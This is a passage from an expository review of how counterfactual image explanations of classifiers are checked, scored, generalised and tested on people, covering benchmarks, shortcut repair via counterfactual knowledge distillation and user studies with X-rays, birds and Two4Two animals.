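*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives this check from Judea Pearl's axioms for counterfactuals. Composition means that changing nothing leaves the image as it was. Effectiveness means that the requested change happens. Reversibility means that making a change and then undoing it restores the original. If F(x, a, b) is the image after an attribute has gone from a to b, then *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures the errors in composition and reversibility as

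‖x − F(x, a, a)‖₁ and ‖x − F(F(x, a, b), b, a)‖₁.

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returned the original photograph would score perfectly on both measures. The measures also don't involve the classifier. A generator that adds makeup whenever it makes hair blond, and removes the makeup when it reverses the change, passes the reversibility test.

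### Undoing part of the change

To find out whether the makeup mattered, one has to undo it and leave the hair blond. If the output stays at y', the flip didn't need the makeup. A second helpful test is to add only the makeup to the original portrait. If that flips the output, the makeup was enough by itself, even if the hair colour was too. CLEAR Image, the method that copies segments between X-rays, uses both tests.

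In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) automate a test that restores regions of the original image to see whether the classifier's decision changes back. They translate an image into another class with a CycleGAN and keep the result only if the classifier gives the new class a score of at least 0.8. An attribution method then ranks the pixels, using the translated image as its reference. The program copies the highest-ranked pixels from the original into the translated image, a few more each time, and records how far the original class's score recovers. Plotting this recovery against the size of the copied region gives a curve, and the area under it lies between 0 and 1. The area is large when restoring a small region is enough to reverse the change in the classifier's decision.

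The hardest test used electron microscope images of connections between nerve cells in fruit flies. A network can identify the chemical messenger a connection releases from these images, but human experts can't, so nobody could spot a wrong explanation by eye. Ranking the pixels by how much they visibly changed scored 0.63, compared with 0.79 for the best attribution method and 0.41 for a random ranking. On handwritten digits, ranking by visible change matched the best method, at 0.84. In complicated images, the most visible change may therefore not be the one that flips the output.

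Copying regions can create seams that affect the classifier, so the team blurred the edges. The scores cover only images the generator could translate, because the team discarded every failed translation.

### Staining or tissue structure

Regions don't help when two changes overlap, such as changes to the colour of a tissue sample and to the shapes of its cells. Laboratories stain tissue to make the cells visible, and the shade varies between hospitals, so a classifier can easily use it as a shortcut. Žigutytė and colleagues examined this in a classifier that uses images of a bowel tumour to predict whether it has high microsatellite instability, a genetic marker.

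MoPaDi's encoder summarises each small tile of a slide as 512 numbers, z, and the classifier combines the numbers from many tiles into a prediction for the patient. To edit a tile, the method follows the gradient d of the target logit:

z' = z + 512 α d,

where α sets the strength of the edit. A diffusion model then decodes z', starting from the noise that reproduces the original tile. Many of the edited tiles had visibly changed colour, which raised the question of whether the colour was moving the prediction.

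The team used a program that transfers stains between images to make two hybrids of each pair. One has the original tissue structure with the new stain, and the other has the new structure with the original stain. If s is the target logit, the contribution of the stain is

½ [s(new stain only) − s(original) + s(both new) − s(new structure only)].

This is the Shapley value for two features, and the structure's contribution is calculated the same way, with the roles swapped. Suppose the logit is −4 for the original, −3 with only the new stain, 3 with only the new structure and 5 with both. The stain contributes ½ (1 + 2) = 1.5 and the structure ½ (7 + 8) = 7.5, which add up to the total change of 9.

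| Direction of the edit | Median change in logit | From structure | From stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards high instability | +8.9 | +7.4 | +1.1 |
| Away from high instability | −7.6 | −6.6 | −0.7 |

These are medians over 108 patients, so the parts don't add up exactly. The structure contributed more than the stain in every patient. This is good evidence that the colour changes were mostly a side effect, although the team cautions that the program separates stain from structure only approximately. For a single tile, the logit of the hybrid with only the new structure is more informative than the average, because it shows whether the structure alone would have flipped the output.

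Žigutytė and colleagues conclude that structure is the main driver of the classifier's decisions. Their figures support a narrower claim because they cover only the edits that MoPaDi made. A search restricted to colour might have found other edits that flip the decision. The classifier also takes its input features from MoPaDi's own encoder, so the generator is more likely to be able to draw what the classifier uses, but a hospital with a different classifier would learn little about that classifier from these results.

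### Small disturbances and a second classifier

Some flips hold only for the exact pixels of x'. In the earlier example of a smile classifier with a quirk, an image with a mouth curve of 0.305 passes the first check, but the output reverts if the curve grows to 0.32. Adding faint noise, shifting the picture by a pixel or saving it in a compressed format can expose such cases. The original photograph should go through the same tests, because if its output changes too, the classifier is fragile in general and the counterfactual image is no less stable than the photograph.

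A more demanding test is to run a retrained copy of the classifier on x'. The smooth counterfactual explorer uses a smoothed copy to guide its search, and testing with that same copy would be circular, so Bender and colleagues train another for the test.

If the change doesn't flip the second classifier's output, it probably exploits a peculiarity of the original classifier's weights. A change that flips both could still be meaningless to people, because some invisible patterns alter the output of every classifier trained on the same data. The test also doesn't detect unnecessary changes. In the 2026 benchmark, 95.4% of the diffusion autoencoder's portrait edits that flipped the original classifier also flipped the second one, even though the edits changed hair, gender and makeup together.

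### What the usual measures leave out

Researchers turn these checks into scores by averaging over many images.

| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of attempts that get the target output | Replacing every cat with the same photograph of a dog scores 100% |
| Distance | Difference from the original in pixels or in a network's features | Favours faint changes all over the image |
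| Realism | Similarity between the generated images and real ones | Ignores whether the classifier responds to the change |
| Sparsity | Concentration of the change in few attributes | Covers only the attributes that someone chose to measure |
| Diversity | 1 − the cosine of the angle between two changes to one image | Two irrelevant changes can be very diverse |
| Non-adversarial rate | Share of flips that also flip a retrained copy | Ignores attempts that fail to flip |

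The Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of realism, compares the average and spread of the features that a network extracts from real and generated images. It measures a whole collection and gives little information about any single image. People can assess single images, and pathologists mistook 41.7% of MoPaDi's generated tiles for real ones. But a realistic image can still have low fidelity. For example, a generated portrait can look flawless and include makeup that the classifier ignores.

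Scores that cover only successful flips can make a method that rarely works look good. In the 2025 benchmark, ACE flipped just 3.4% of the artificial squares, yet it scored 100% for non-adversarial rate and 99.5% for sparsity. On tissue images, DiME flipped 93% of decisions and the smooth counterfactual explorer only 53%. But only 44.6% of DiME's flips also worked on the copy, compared with all of the explorer's, so about 41% of DiME's attempts and 53% of the explorer's flipped both classifiers. The 2026 benchmark reports this combined figure as the non-adversarial flip rate.

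The two benchmarks also define sparsity differently. With Δ as the list of changes in d attributes, the 2026 version is

sparsity = (√d − ‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂) / (√d − 1).

For changes of 0.8 and 0.1 in two attributes, this formula gives 0.72 and the 2025 formula gives 0.875, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

Two further measures require knowing which shortcut the classifier has learned. Unbiasedness compares how often the edits mainly change the classifier's dominant feature with how often that feature decides the output. If r is the ratio of these two rates, the score is exp(−|ln r|), so ratios of 0.5 and 2 both score 50%. Gain measures how much the counterfactual images help to repair the classifier. A simulated teacher who knows the true classes finds the images in which only the shortcut changed, and these are added to the training data with their original labels. If retraining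 raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, it removes half the errors, so the gain is 50%.

Bender and colleagues give gain the most weight because a classifier learns nothing from an invisible pattern. That is a good reason when comparing methods, but they compute gain from about a thousand counterfactual images, so a high gain doesn't show that the single image somebody has to judge is reliable.

The choice of measure can determine which explanation ranks higher. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three tests for feature attributions and selected features can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an evaluator should justify the test by the explanation's claim and its intended use, and suggest that a similar analysis may apply to counterfactuals.

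### How the recent methods score

The 2026 benchmark covers three classifiers with known shortcuts. Background brightness predicts the class of the artificial squares, gender predicts blond hair, and the hospital predicts tumours in tissue.

| Images | Method | Non-adversarial flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Unbiasedness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Smooth counterfactual explorer | 92.1 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 90.6 |
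| Squares | DiDAE | 81.9 | 84.3 | 75.5 | 66.1 | 96.5 | 77.0 |
| Portraits | Smooth counterfactual explorer | 96.5 | 96.5 | 29.5 | 22.8 | 77.9 | 23.4 |
| Portraits | DiDAE | 58.9 | 82.7 | 61.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 35.5 |
| Tissue | Smooth counterfactual explorer | 43.0 | 78.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 22.2 |
| Tissue | DiDAE | 58.3 | 61.7 | 31.5 | 7.9 | 56.8 | 35.0 |

The older methods usually did worse. On the squares, ACE, FastDiME and DiME flipped both classifiers in only 1.2% to 8.0% of cases. On tissue, DiME reached 49.5%, more than the smooth counterfactual explorer, but DiME's gain was −3.9%, so retraining on its images made the classifier slightly worse.

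A good score can be misleading. On the portraits, the smooth counterfactual explorer has by far the higher flip rate, but many edits in a random selection painted masks and textures over the faces. Bender and colleagues deliberately left realism and distance out of the benchmark, because realism scores are computed over sets of images and distance scores are better for faint, scattered changes. A realism score might have been a useful warning here. They instead print the random selection in full, which is probably better evidence than either score.

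DiDAE has a lower flip rate on portraits because the classifier relies on both hair colour and gender. When an edit changes only one of them, the other still supports the original class. A sparser edit is easier to understand but less likely to flip the output.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. On portraits and tissue, the smooth counterfactual explorer ran only once, and DiDAE's gain on tissue varied by about 10 points between runs. The network that measures portrait attributes was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary, which favours DiDAE on sparsity, diversity and unbiasedness. The same researcher led the work on both methods and both versions of the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

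### Leaving out the generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* proposes a method that doesn't use a generator. For a brain scan that the classifier classifies as healthy, the method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. A separate program has already identified which pixels of that diseased scan are sufficient for the output "tumour". The method places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and gradually moves the pixel values inside it towards the values of those sufficient pixels, running the classifier after each step. If the output doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

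The better of two versions flipped the classifier's decision on 85% of brain scans while staying within a perceptual distance of 0.25 from the original, and on 67% of skin images within 0.48. MoPaDi, retrained on the same data, also flipped many decisions, but its images were further from the originals, and some showed what looked like a different sample.

Without a generator, the method avoids reconstruction error and any learned association between blond hair and makeup. The patch can still be an adversarial pattern, and the evaluation measured only flips and distances, so the tests with small disturbances and a second classifier are still necessary. The method also smooths the edges of a successful patch after its last run of the classifier, so users should run the classifier again on the smoothed image.

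## From one image to the classifier in general

A counterfactual image that passes these checks shows how the classifier treats one photograph, but people who build or audit classifiers usually want to know how it treats thousands. They can make the same edit to many images, such as widening every cat's pupils, and average the changes in the logit. This gives the attribute's average effect, which *Explaining in Style* relates to the average causal effect in statistics. This average is useful, but very different patterns of individual effects can produce the same value.

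### An example with 100 images

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "cat", and each has a score (the dog logit minus the cat logit) of −1, one unit short of the decision boundary. Adding attribute A to the photographs raises every score by 0.1. Adding attribute B instead raises two scores by 5 and leaves the other 98 unchanged. Adding attribute C instead raises 50 scores by 2 and lowers the other 50 by 2.

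| Attribute | Average effect | Median size of the effect | Photographs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 50 |

A leaves every photograph at −0.9. B takes two photographs to +4, and C takes half to +1 and the other half to −3. A ranking by average effect would put C last, although C flips far more photographs than A or B. A and B would tie, although B raises two of the 100 photographs by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives an average of (2 × 5)/100 = 0.1.

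Counting flips also has a weakness, because the count depends on how far the photographs start from the boundary. A would have flipped all 100 if they had all started at −0.05, and C would have flipped none if they had all started at −3. It is therefore best to report the average, the spread of the individual effects and the number of flips together.

Averaging within groups can recover some of what the overall average loses. If C raised the score of every kitten photograph by 2 and lowered the score of every adult cat photograph by 2, each group's average would be correct for every photograph in it. But someone would first have to think of splitting the photographs by age.

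AttFind, the procedure that selects StylEx's attributes, looks for the largest average increase, so it would never select C. It has a better chance of finding B, because it removes images that earlier attributes already explain. If only ten photographs remained, including the two that B affects, B's average would rise from 0.1 to 1. Averaging SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores over many images has the same drawback as averaging the effects of edits, and each score already involves averaging.

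### Average and individual effects in trained classifiers

For example, the five attributes that most influenced StylEx's perceived-age classifier in one portrait were not the five with the largest average effect. This makes sense because glasses and hair colour are among the leading attributes on average, but adding glasses can hardly affect the score of someone who already wears them. A single portrait can't show how often the two rankings differ.

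Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, measured individual effects more systematically. They built Two4Two, a program that draws abstract animals made of eight blocks. An animal is a "Peeky" if one pair of its legs sits inwards and a "Stretchy" if that pair sits outwards. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to the class, while its posture and the background were not. Because a program draws the images, the researchers could redraw any of them with only one property changed, which no generator of realistic photographs can guarantee.

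They trained a classifier that was right on 96.7% of test images, then changed one property at a time.

| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | Median size of the logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
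| Background | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit changes explained by a straight-line relation with the property. It is close to 1 for leg position, because moving the legs further out pushes the score towards "Stretchy" in nearly every image. It is almost 0 for the background. Changing the background moves the logit about as much as changing the block shape does, but it raises the logit in some images and lowers it in others. The background resembles attribute C on a smaller scale.

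For about one image in 38, a different background would have changed the output. An explanation of one of those outputs should mention the background, but it would be wrong to say that the classifier takes, say, a red background as a sign of a Stretchy. Only block shape has an effect in a consistent direction, though counting flips alone would make bending seem almost as important.

Sixt and colleagues interpret an R² near zero to mean that the direction is random. This is the most likely explanation here, since the background was unrelated to the class in training. However, R² would also be near zero if both very red and very blue backgrounds raised the score and neutral ones lowered it, because a straight line can't fit a curve that rises at both ends. Plotting the changes would distinguish the two cases.

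### Reading a rule off one picture

The opposite mistake is to treat one counterfactual as a general rule. A viewer who sees one of the two photographs that B affects may conclude that B strongly favours "dog", which is wrong for the other 98 photographs. With C, two viewers who see different photographs may infer opposite rules.

People seem prone to generalising from explanations of single cases. *ExSum* (2022) argues that they rarely study the explanation of one input for its own sake. For example, they see that some strongly emotional words contributed a lot to a sentiment classifier's output and conclude that all such words do. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people mistakenly drew general conclusions from explanations of single cases, and conclusions about single cases from general explanations. In the Two4Two study, most participants who expected every image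 to fit a rule missed the colour bias.

A single case is weak evidence for a rule. If an edit worked on only 5% of all images, it would still flip a randomly chosen image one time in 20. So after one such flip, the true share could be as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the edit flips ten random images out of ten, the share could still be as low as 74%, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. It takes 59 flips in a row to support the claim that the edit works on at least 95% of images.

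Finding no effect in a small sample is weak evidence too. B affects two of the 100 photographs, so a random sample of ten would miss both 81% of the time. The pictures in papers and presentations are also rarely random, because people choose ones where the change is easy to see.

*ExSum* proposes writing the generalisation down as a summary. This is good advice for counterfactuals, because anyone can test a claim such as "larger pupils make 'dog' more likely in most cat photographs" on new photographs. Such a claim differs in kind from one about a single cat. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation, some of which concern a single input and others the system's overall reasoning.

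### Choosing between the average and the single case

A counterfactual for one image can't show whether a classifier is biased overall. If a hospital wants to know whether its classifier of eye photographs systematically predicts lower haemoglobin for people who wear eyeliner, it needs the average effect of eyeliner across many images. Preferably, it would calculate this average separately for men and women and for different age groups, since opposite effects in two groups can cancel out.

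A feature's average effect across photographs is a poor explanation of why one patient's photograph got a low score. Eyeliner may lower most scores but have made no difference to this one. The answer given to the patient should be based on running the classifier again on the same photograph with the eyeliner removed.

Safety questions often require a search for the rare images with large effects, rather than an average or a single case. If attribute B were a watermark on chest X-rays, an average effect of 0.1 would look harmless, even though the watermark would change the result for two patients in every hundred.

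Seeing both kinds of explanation can also help. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people tried to predict whether a classifier would label images "zebra". One group saw a general explanation of the classifier, and another also saw an explanation of each image. The group that saw both did significantly better, averaging 0.82. Comparing the two explanations can show that an image is an exception, which neither would reveal alone.

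### From many counterfactuals to a few patterns

The simplest way to generalise is to look for one change that works on every image. In *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods for tabular data, AReS, which looks for a single fixed change, had only moderate success. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, which keep the direction of the change the same but adjust its size, changed the output in all or nearly all cases.

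Suppose three inputs are 1, 2 and 4 units short of the boundary, and a step in some direction adds 2 units. That step takes the first input past the boundary and the second exactly to it, but leaves the third 2 units short. Multiplying the step by slightly more than 0.5, 1 and 2, respectively, would flip all three.

Applying one change to a whole group can also push members at the edge into regions with few real examples, even if the change suits those at the centre. In images, the equivalent might be an edit that looks natural on most faces but gives a few people unrealistic pupils.

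In *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), Sobieski and Biecek find a single latent direction that produces counterfactuals for an entire dataset. To find it, they make small changes to the latent coordinates of one source image and use a stand-in for the classifier. A single direction is an efficient summary, but it tends to combine everything that changes the output, as the diffusion autoencoder did with hair, gender and makeup.

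An alternative is to generate separate counterfactuals first and then group them. The smooth counterfactual explorer of Bender and colleagues does this with k-means clustering. It represents each change as a list of differences in latent space and picks several centres. It assigns each change to the centre with the most similar direction, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two changes, so it doesn't depend on their size.

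Suppose four counterfactuals for a classifier of blond hair change lightness of hair and apparent masculinity by the following amounts.

| Image | Lightness of hair | Masculinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The cosine between the first two changes is 0.99, although one is much larger than the other. The cosine between the first and third is 0.01. The clustering therefore produces one group that darkens the hair and another that makes the face more masculine. An average of all four changes would be (−0.25, 0.375), which describes none of them.

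The team found this kind of split in a real blond-hair classifier. Some counterfactuals changed the hair colour, while others changed male or female features, which revealed that the classifier was using a shortcut. For a smile classifier, one kind of edit covered the smile with heavy makeup, and another outlined the face in black without changing the smile.

In the example with four images, the explorer's ranking by average size would put masculinity first, since its average change has a length of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the hair. This order doesn't depend on how many images each group contains, so a group of two large edits could come before a group of 90 small ones. Anyone using the ranking to describe the classifier should also check each group's size and effect on the output.

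Baia and Cavallaro instead group explanations that consist of words. They collected the tags whose removal changed a privacy classifier's output from "private" to "public", converted the tags into numbers that represent their meaning, and used a clustering program to find topics. In one collection of photographs, the topics were mostly nudity and intimate moments. In the other, they were much more varied and included documents, personal belongings such as smartphones, and cars with visible number plates. A classifier trained on the first collection may therefore learn a narrow definition of privacy.

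Baia and Cavallaro acknowledge that the topics depend on the program's settings. The topics also lack anything the explanations leave out. If the tags omit the people around a table, as they did for one photograph, clustering cannot show that the presence of people was enough to make the classifier label the image "private".

### Ranking directions by verified flips

DiDAE, the method that edits an image along one direction of a dictionary, can also start from the directions and ask which of them the classifier uses. In Bender and colleagues' 2026 paper, the ranking begins by approximating the classifier with a weighted sum of the dictionary's components. If a_i lists the amount of each component in image i, and y_i is the difference between the classifier's two class scores, the method chooses weights β and a constant b that minimise

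average of (β·a_i + b − y_i)² + λ Σ|β_k|.

The penalty λ makes most weights exactly zero, and the components with nonzero weights become the candidates. For each image and candidate, the method then does the following.

1. Move the component to the end of its usual range that should bring the image closer to the boundary.
2. Check whether the approximation predicts a flip, and skip the edit if it doesn't.
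3. Generate the edited picture and run the real classifier on it.
4. Measure the component in the new picture to check that it moved in the intended direction.

An edit that passes every check is a verified flip, and the directions with the most verified flips come first. The checks are needed because a direction can have hundreds of predicted flips and hardly any real ones, as happened with the fireboat classifier.

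The team applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions made for a different vision model. Researchers usually explore such a dictionary by looking at the images in which each direction is strongest. For these photographs, that led to a direction named "trains", which doesn't help explain how the classifier tells the two kinds of railway car apart.

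The ranking contained only four directions with verified flips. The top one was automatically labelled "bin", but the edited pictures showed that it changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence of the car's type. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third. Earlier research had identified graffiti as a misleading sign of freight cars, but the reliance on tracks was a new finding.

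The pictures also showed that the name "tracks" was misleadingly broad. The direction represented a central view down a receding track, often with no car in it, and the classifier labelled the empty track "freight car". Many edits rearranged the whole scene, so the 40 flips are better evidence about this type of view than about the rails themselves.

Retraining the classifier with counterfactual images along the tracks direction raised its average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the remaining error. This average gives equal weight to four groups: freight cars and passenger cars, each with and without tracks. Before retraining, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the freight car error would raise the average by 0.9 percentage points and correcting the passenger car error by 1.5,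 so a single photograph could account for an improvement of this size.

The fireboat classifier, which relied on water jets by design, provides stronger evidence that such repairs work. Retraining it along the directions the team judged misleading raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, where relying on jets does the most harm, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one.

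Counting verified flips avoids one problem with averages, since attribute A would score zero and B's two flips would count. But the first step still relies on a general trend. C pushes half the images one way and half the other, so it would probably get a weight of zero and never be checked. The penalty might also eliminate B, because B affects so few images. A short ranking therefore shows some of the directions the classifier uses, but there may be others.

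### Repairing the classifier with its own counterfactuals

The retraining method, called counterfactual knowledge distillation, works in a loop. Bender, Anders and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and Bender, Delzer and colleagues extended it in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). Both titles refer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. Researchers use the name for classifiers that rely on shortcuts.

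1. For each training image x with label y, generate a counterfactual image x' for another class.
2. Have a teacher compare the two and decide whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add x' to the training data with the original label y.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
5. Generate new counterfactuals, measure how many the teacher accepts, and repeat if necessary.

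For example, suppose a classifier has seen hardly any blond men and treats masculine features as a sign of "not blond". A counterfactual for a blond woman may show a man with the same blond hair, whom the classifier labels "not blond". The teacher finds that the hair hasn't changed, so the image is added to the training data with the label "blond", providing an example of the kind that was scarce. If the edit had darkened the hair, the teacher would have accepted the image as a true counterfactual. The 2023 version gave true counterfactuals the target label, while the 2026 version discards them.

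Step 5 is necessary because ordinary validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a classifier that relies on it can look very accurate. In one example, the task was to separate two stages of follicle in microscope images of rat ovaries. The stages differ in their layers of cells, but follicles at the later stage are also usually bigger. Of 1,507 images, 776 showed small early follicles, 459 big late ones, 155 big early ones and 117 small late ones. A rule that used only size would be right on 1,235 images, or 82%. But its average accuracy across the four groups would be 50%, because it would get every image right in two groups and every image wrong in the other two.

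The next table gives the average group accuracy before and after the repair, along with the best result from other correction methods.

| Images | Shortcut | Before | Best other method | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling portraits | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond portraits | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
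| Tumour tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

New counterfactuals confirmed that the classifiers had changed. Counterfactuals made before the repair altered the size of the follicle, the copyright tag or the makeup, while those made afterwards altered the inner cells, the facial expression or the hair colour. An explanation of an old decision may therefore no longer hold for the repaired classifier.

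Extra images alone don't explain the improvement. When a "random teacher" accepted or rejected counterfactuals of the squares at random, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The quality of the counterfactuals also matters. On tumour tissue, replacing the smooth counterfactual explorer with ACE, DiME or FastDiME left accuracy between 48.4% and 55.3%, so the repair did nothing or made the classifier worse.

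The main reservation is that the teacher in most experiments was another classifier, trained on data without the shortcut. Someone who had such data could train on it directly. The researchers also gave the competing methods perfect group labels, so the comparison is between two kinds of privileged information. A human teacher improved the classifier of squares too, but judging thousands of pairs of pictures by hand is impractical.

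DiDAE reduces this work by letting a person judge each direction once. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals for each combination, the number of judgements falls from 3,000 to 10. On the artificial squares, the repair removed 80.1% of the error with this method and 79.2% when the teacher judged every image. On the portraits of blond people, judging only the directions lowered the figure from 32.7% to 20.9%. The directions there were less cleanly separated, so a single judgement was wrong for some of the images it covered.

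## Whether people learn more about the classifier

Teachers who use counterfactuals to repair a classifier must be able to tell what the pictures show, and so must people who are given them as an explanation of a decision that affects them. Researchers have seldom tested whether people can do this. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 36 included any evaluation with users and only about 7% tested competing methods on people.

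### What the studies measure

The existing studies measure quite different things, and a poor explanation could do well on any of them.

| What people do | Example | How a poor explanation could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the explanation | Say how satisfying it is | It looks clear but shows a change the classifier ignores |
| Name the change | Describe how two portraits differ | The change is obvious but barely affects the output |
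| Predict the classifier | Guess its output for an X-ray | The explanation gives away the answer |
| Find its shortcuts | Say whether it uses colour | The shortcut is easy to guess without any explanation |
| Learn the task | Tell two species of bird apart | It shows a real difference between the species that the classifier doesn't use |

In some studies, people answered questions only about the images. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), 34 people judged whether edited images looked real and whether, for example, an edited cat was still a cat. In *DiG-IN* (2023), 30 volunteers compared two methods' counterfactual images side by side. In StylEx's study, participants were asked to recognise and name the changes, but not to predict the classifier's output.

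People's approval of a system is a poor guide to how well they understand it. Delaney and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not improve participants' accuracy on test cases, yet participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Sixt and colleagues considered asking people whether a classifier was fit for use, but in their pilot studies people said yes even when they knew it was biased.

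### Learning to recognise birds

Goyal and colleagues, whose method copies regions between photographs, tested whether their explanations could teach people to tell bird species apart. Each session covered two species, labelled only "Alpha" and "Bravo". In the training phase, the participant sorted nine photographs with an example of each species in view. After a wrong answer, participants in one version of the study saw highlights on the regions that the counterfactual method had picked out in the two birds. In another version they saw a heat map, and in a third they were told only that the answer was wrong. The participant then sorted five new photographs from memory.

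The 26 participants were graduate students in machine learning, who completed 6.2 sessions each on average. On tests of five photographs, their average accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactual explanations, 74.3% with heat maps and 71.1% with neither. Researchers usually require a confidence level of 95%, but the advantage over no explanation reached 87% and the advantage over heat maps only 51%. If counterfactual explanations and heat maps taught equally well, chance would still produce a difference as large as the one between them about half the time. A follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning found a larger gain, from 61.7% without explanations to 72.4% with them, but the study was too small to be conclusive.

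Even a clear result would have shown what the students learned about birds, not what they learned about the classifier. The highlighted regions lay inside the bird's outline 97% of the time, so students could mostly learn sensible things about birds from this classifier. If it had recognised seabirds by the water behind them, a faithful explanation would have highlighted the water, and the students would have done badly on seabirds photographed on land. Explanations score well on a test like this when they match the truth about the birds, so one that correctly reveals a shortcut can score badly.

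### Predicting a classifier of chest X-rays

Mertes and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier's decisions. They analysed the answers of 118 people, only eight of whom reported any experience in health care. Each person saw 12 X-rays and one kind of explanation, which was either counterfactual images from GANterfactual, heat maps from LIME, or heat maps from LRP. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels. A slider gradually turned the original X-ray into the counterfactual image or overlaid the heat map.

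In a pilot study, participants often assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did. The team therefore asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking them to predict the classifier's. The classifier misdiagnosed half of the 12 X-rays, so participants could not predict its answers well just by being good at diagnosis. After each prediction, they learned the classifier's actual answer.

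People with counterfactuals predicted the classifier's decisions much better. Their average score was higher than the LRP group's by 1.47 times the typical spread within a group, and higher than the LIME group's by 1.55 times. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with counterfactuals would have beaten about 93% of the people with heat maps. They were also more satisfied with the explanations, by 0.70 and 0.64 times the spread, and more confident in their predictions, though only in the correct ones. They trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did, even though the LIME group predicted its decisions far less well. This is another sign that people's trust in a classifier does not always match their understanding of it.

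However, participants could use the slider while making their predictions, and the counterfactual images strongly hinted at the answer because GANterfactual's images nearly always flip the classifier's output. If moving the slider made the lungs cloudier, the classifier had almost certainly classified the original as healthy. Heat maps didn't reveal the output in this way, because clear and cloudy lungs differ in much the same places. A participant who noticed this would have been correct and confident even without being able to predict the output for an X-ray shown without an explanation.

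The written answers are better evidence of understanding. After the 12 predictions, participants described what they thought the classifier looked for. The team gave up to one point each for mentioning cloudiness in pneumonia and clarity in healthy lungs. The counterfactual group outscored the LRP group by 0.85 times the spread of scores and the LIME group by 0.66 times. People shown heat maps often named parts of the body instead, such as the spine or abdomen.

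This scoring assumes that the classifier relies on cloudiness, because cloudiness defined the labels it learned from. If the classifier had been using the abdomen, a correct answer would have been scored as wrong. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't distinguish a benefit of counterfactuals from harm done by confusing heat maps. Mertes and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest where texture matters more than the position of objects, as it does in these X-rays.

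Withholding the explanation during the test would remove the hint. *VisionLogic* (2025) did this in a study of a different kind of explanation. Participants first studied images with explanations and the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output from new images alone. A control group never saw explanations.

Including a control group can change a study's conclusion considerably. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a controlled study with tabular data, found that ordinary counterfactuals did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with no explanation, but interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single point, did. A plausible reason is that a single changed case, like a single counterfactual image, leaves people to guess how far the result extends.

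### Finding the shortcuts in Two4Two

In the most informative study of image counterfactuals, Sixt and colleagues tested people on a classifier whose relevant attributes the researchers already knew. The images came from Two4Two, their program that draws animals made of blocks. Because the animals are invented, participants had no prior opinions about which attributes should matter. They judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier and justified each answer in writing. Leg position, colour and block shape were relevant, while background and posture were not.

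The team preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and main statistical tests before collecting data. They first gave 50 people a simple grid of images sorted by the classifier's score. Of the 43 whose answers they kept, 86% recognised that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did, which left room for a better explanation to help.

The main study had 240 participants with academic degrees, divided equally among three kinds of explanation, each with its own training video and comprehension tests. One group saw a grid of 50 images in five columns. The classifier's certainty was very high for images in the outer columns and low for those in the middle column. The grid is a demanding comparison because anyone who can run a classifier can make one without a generator.

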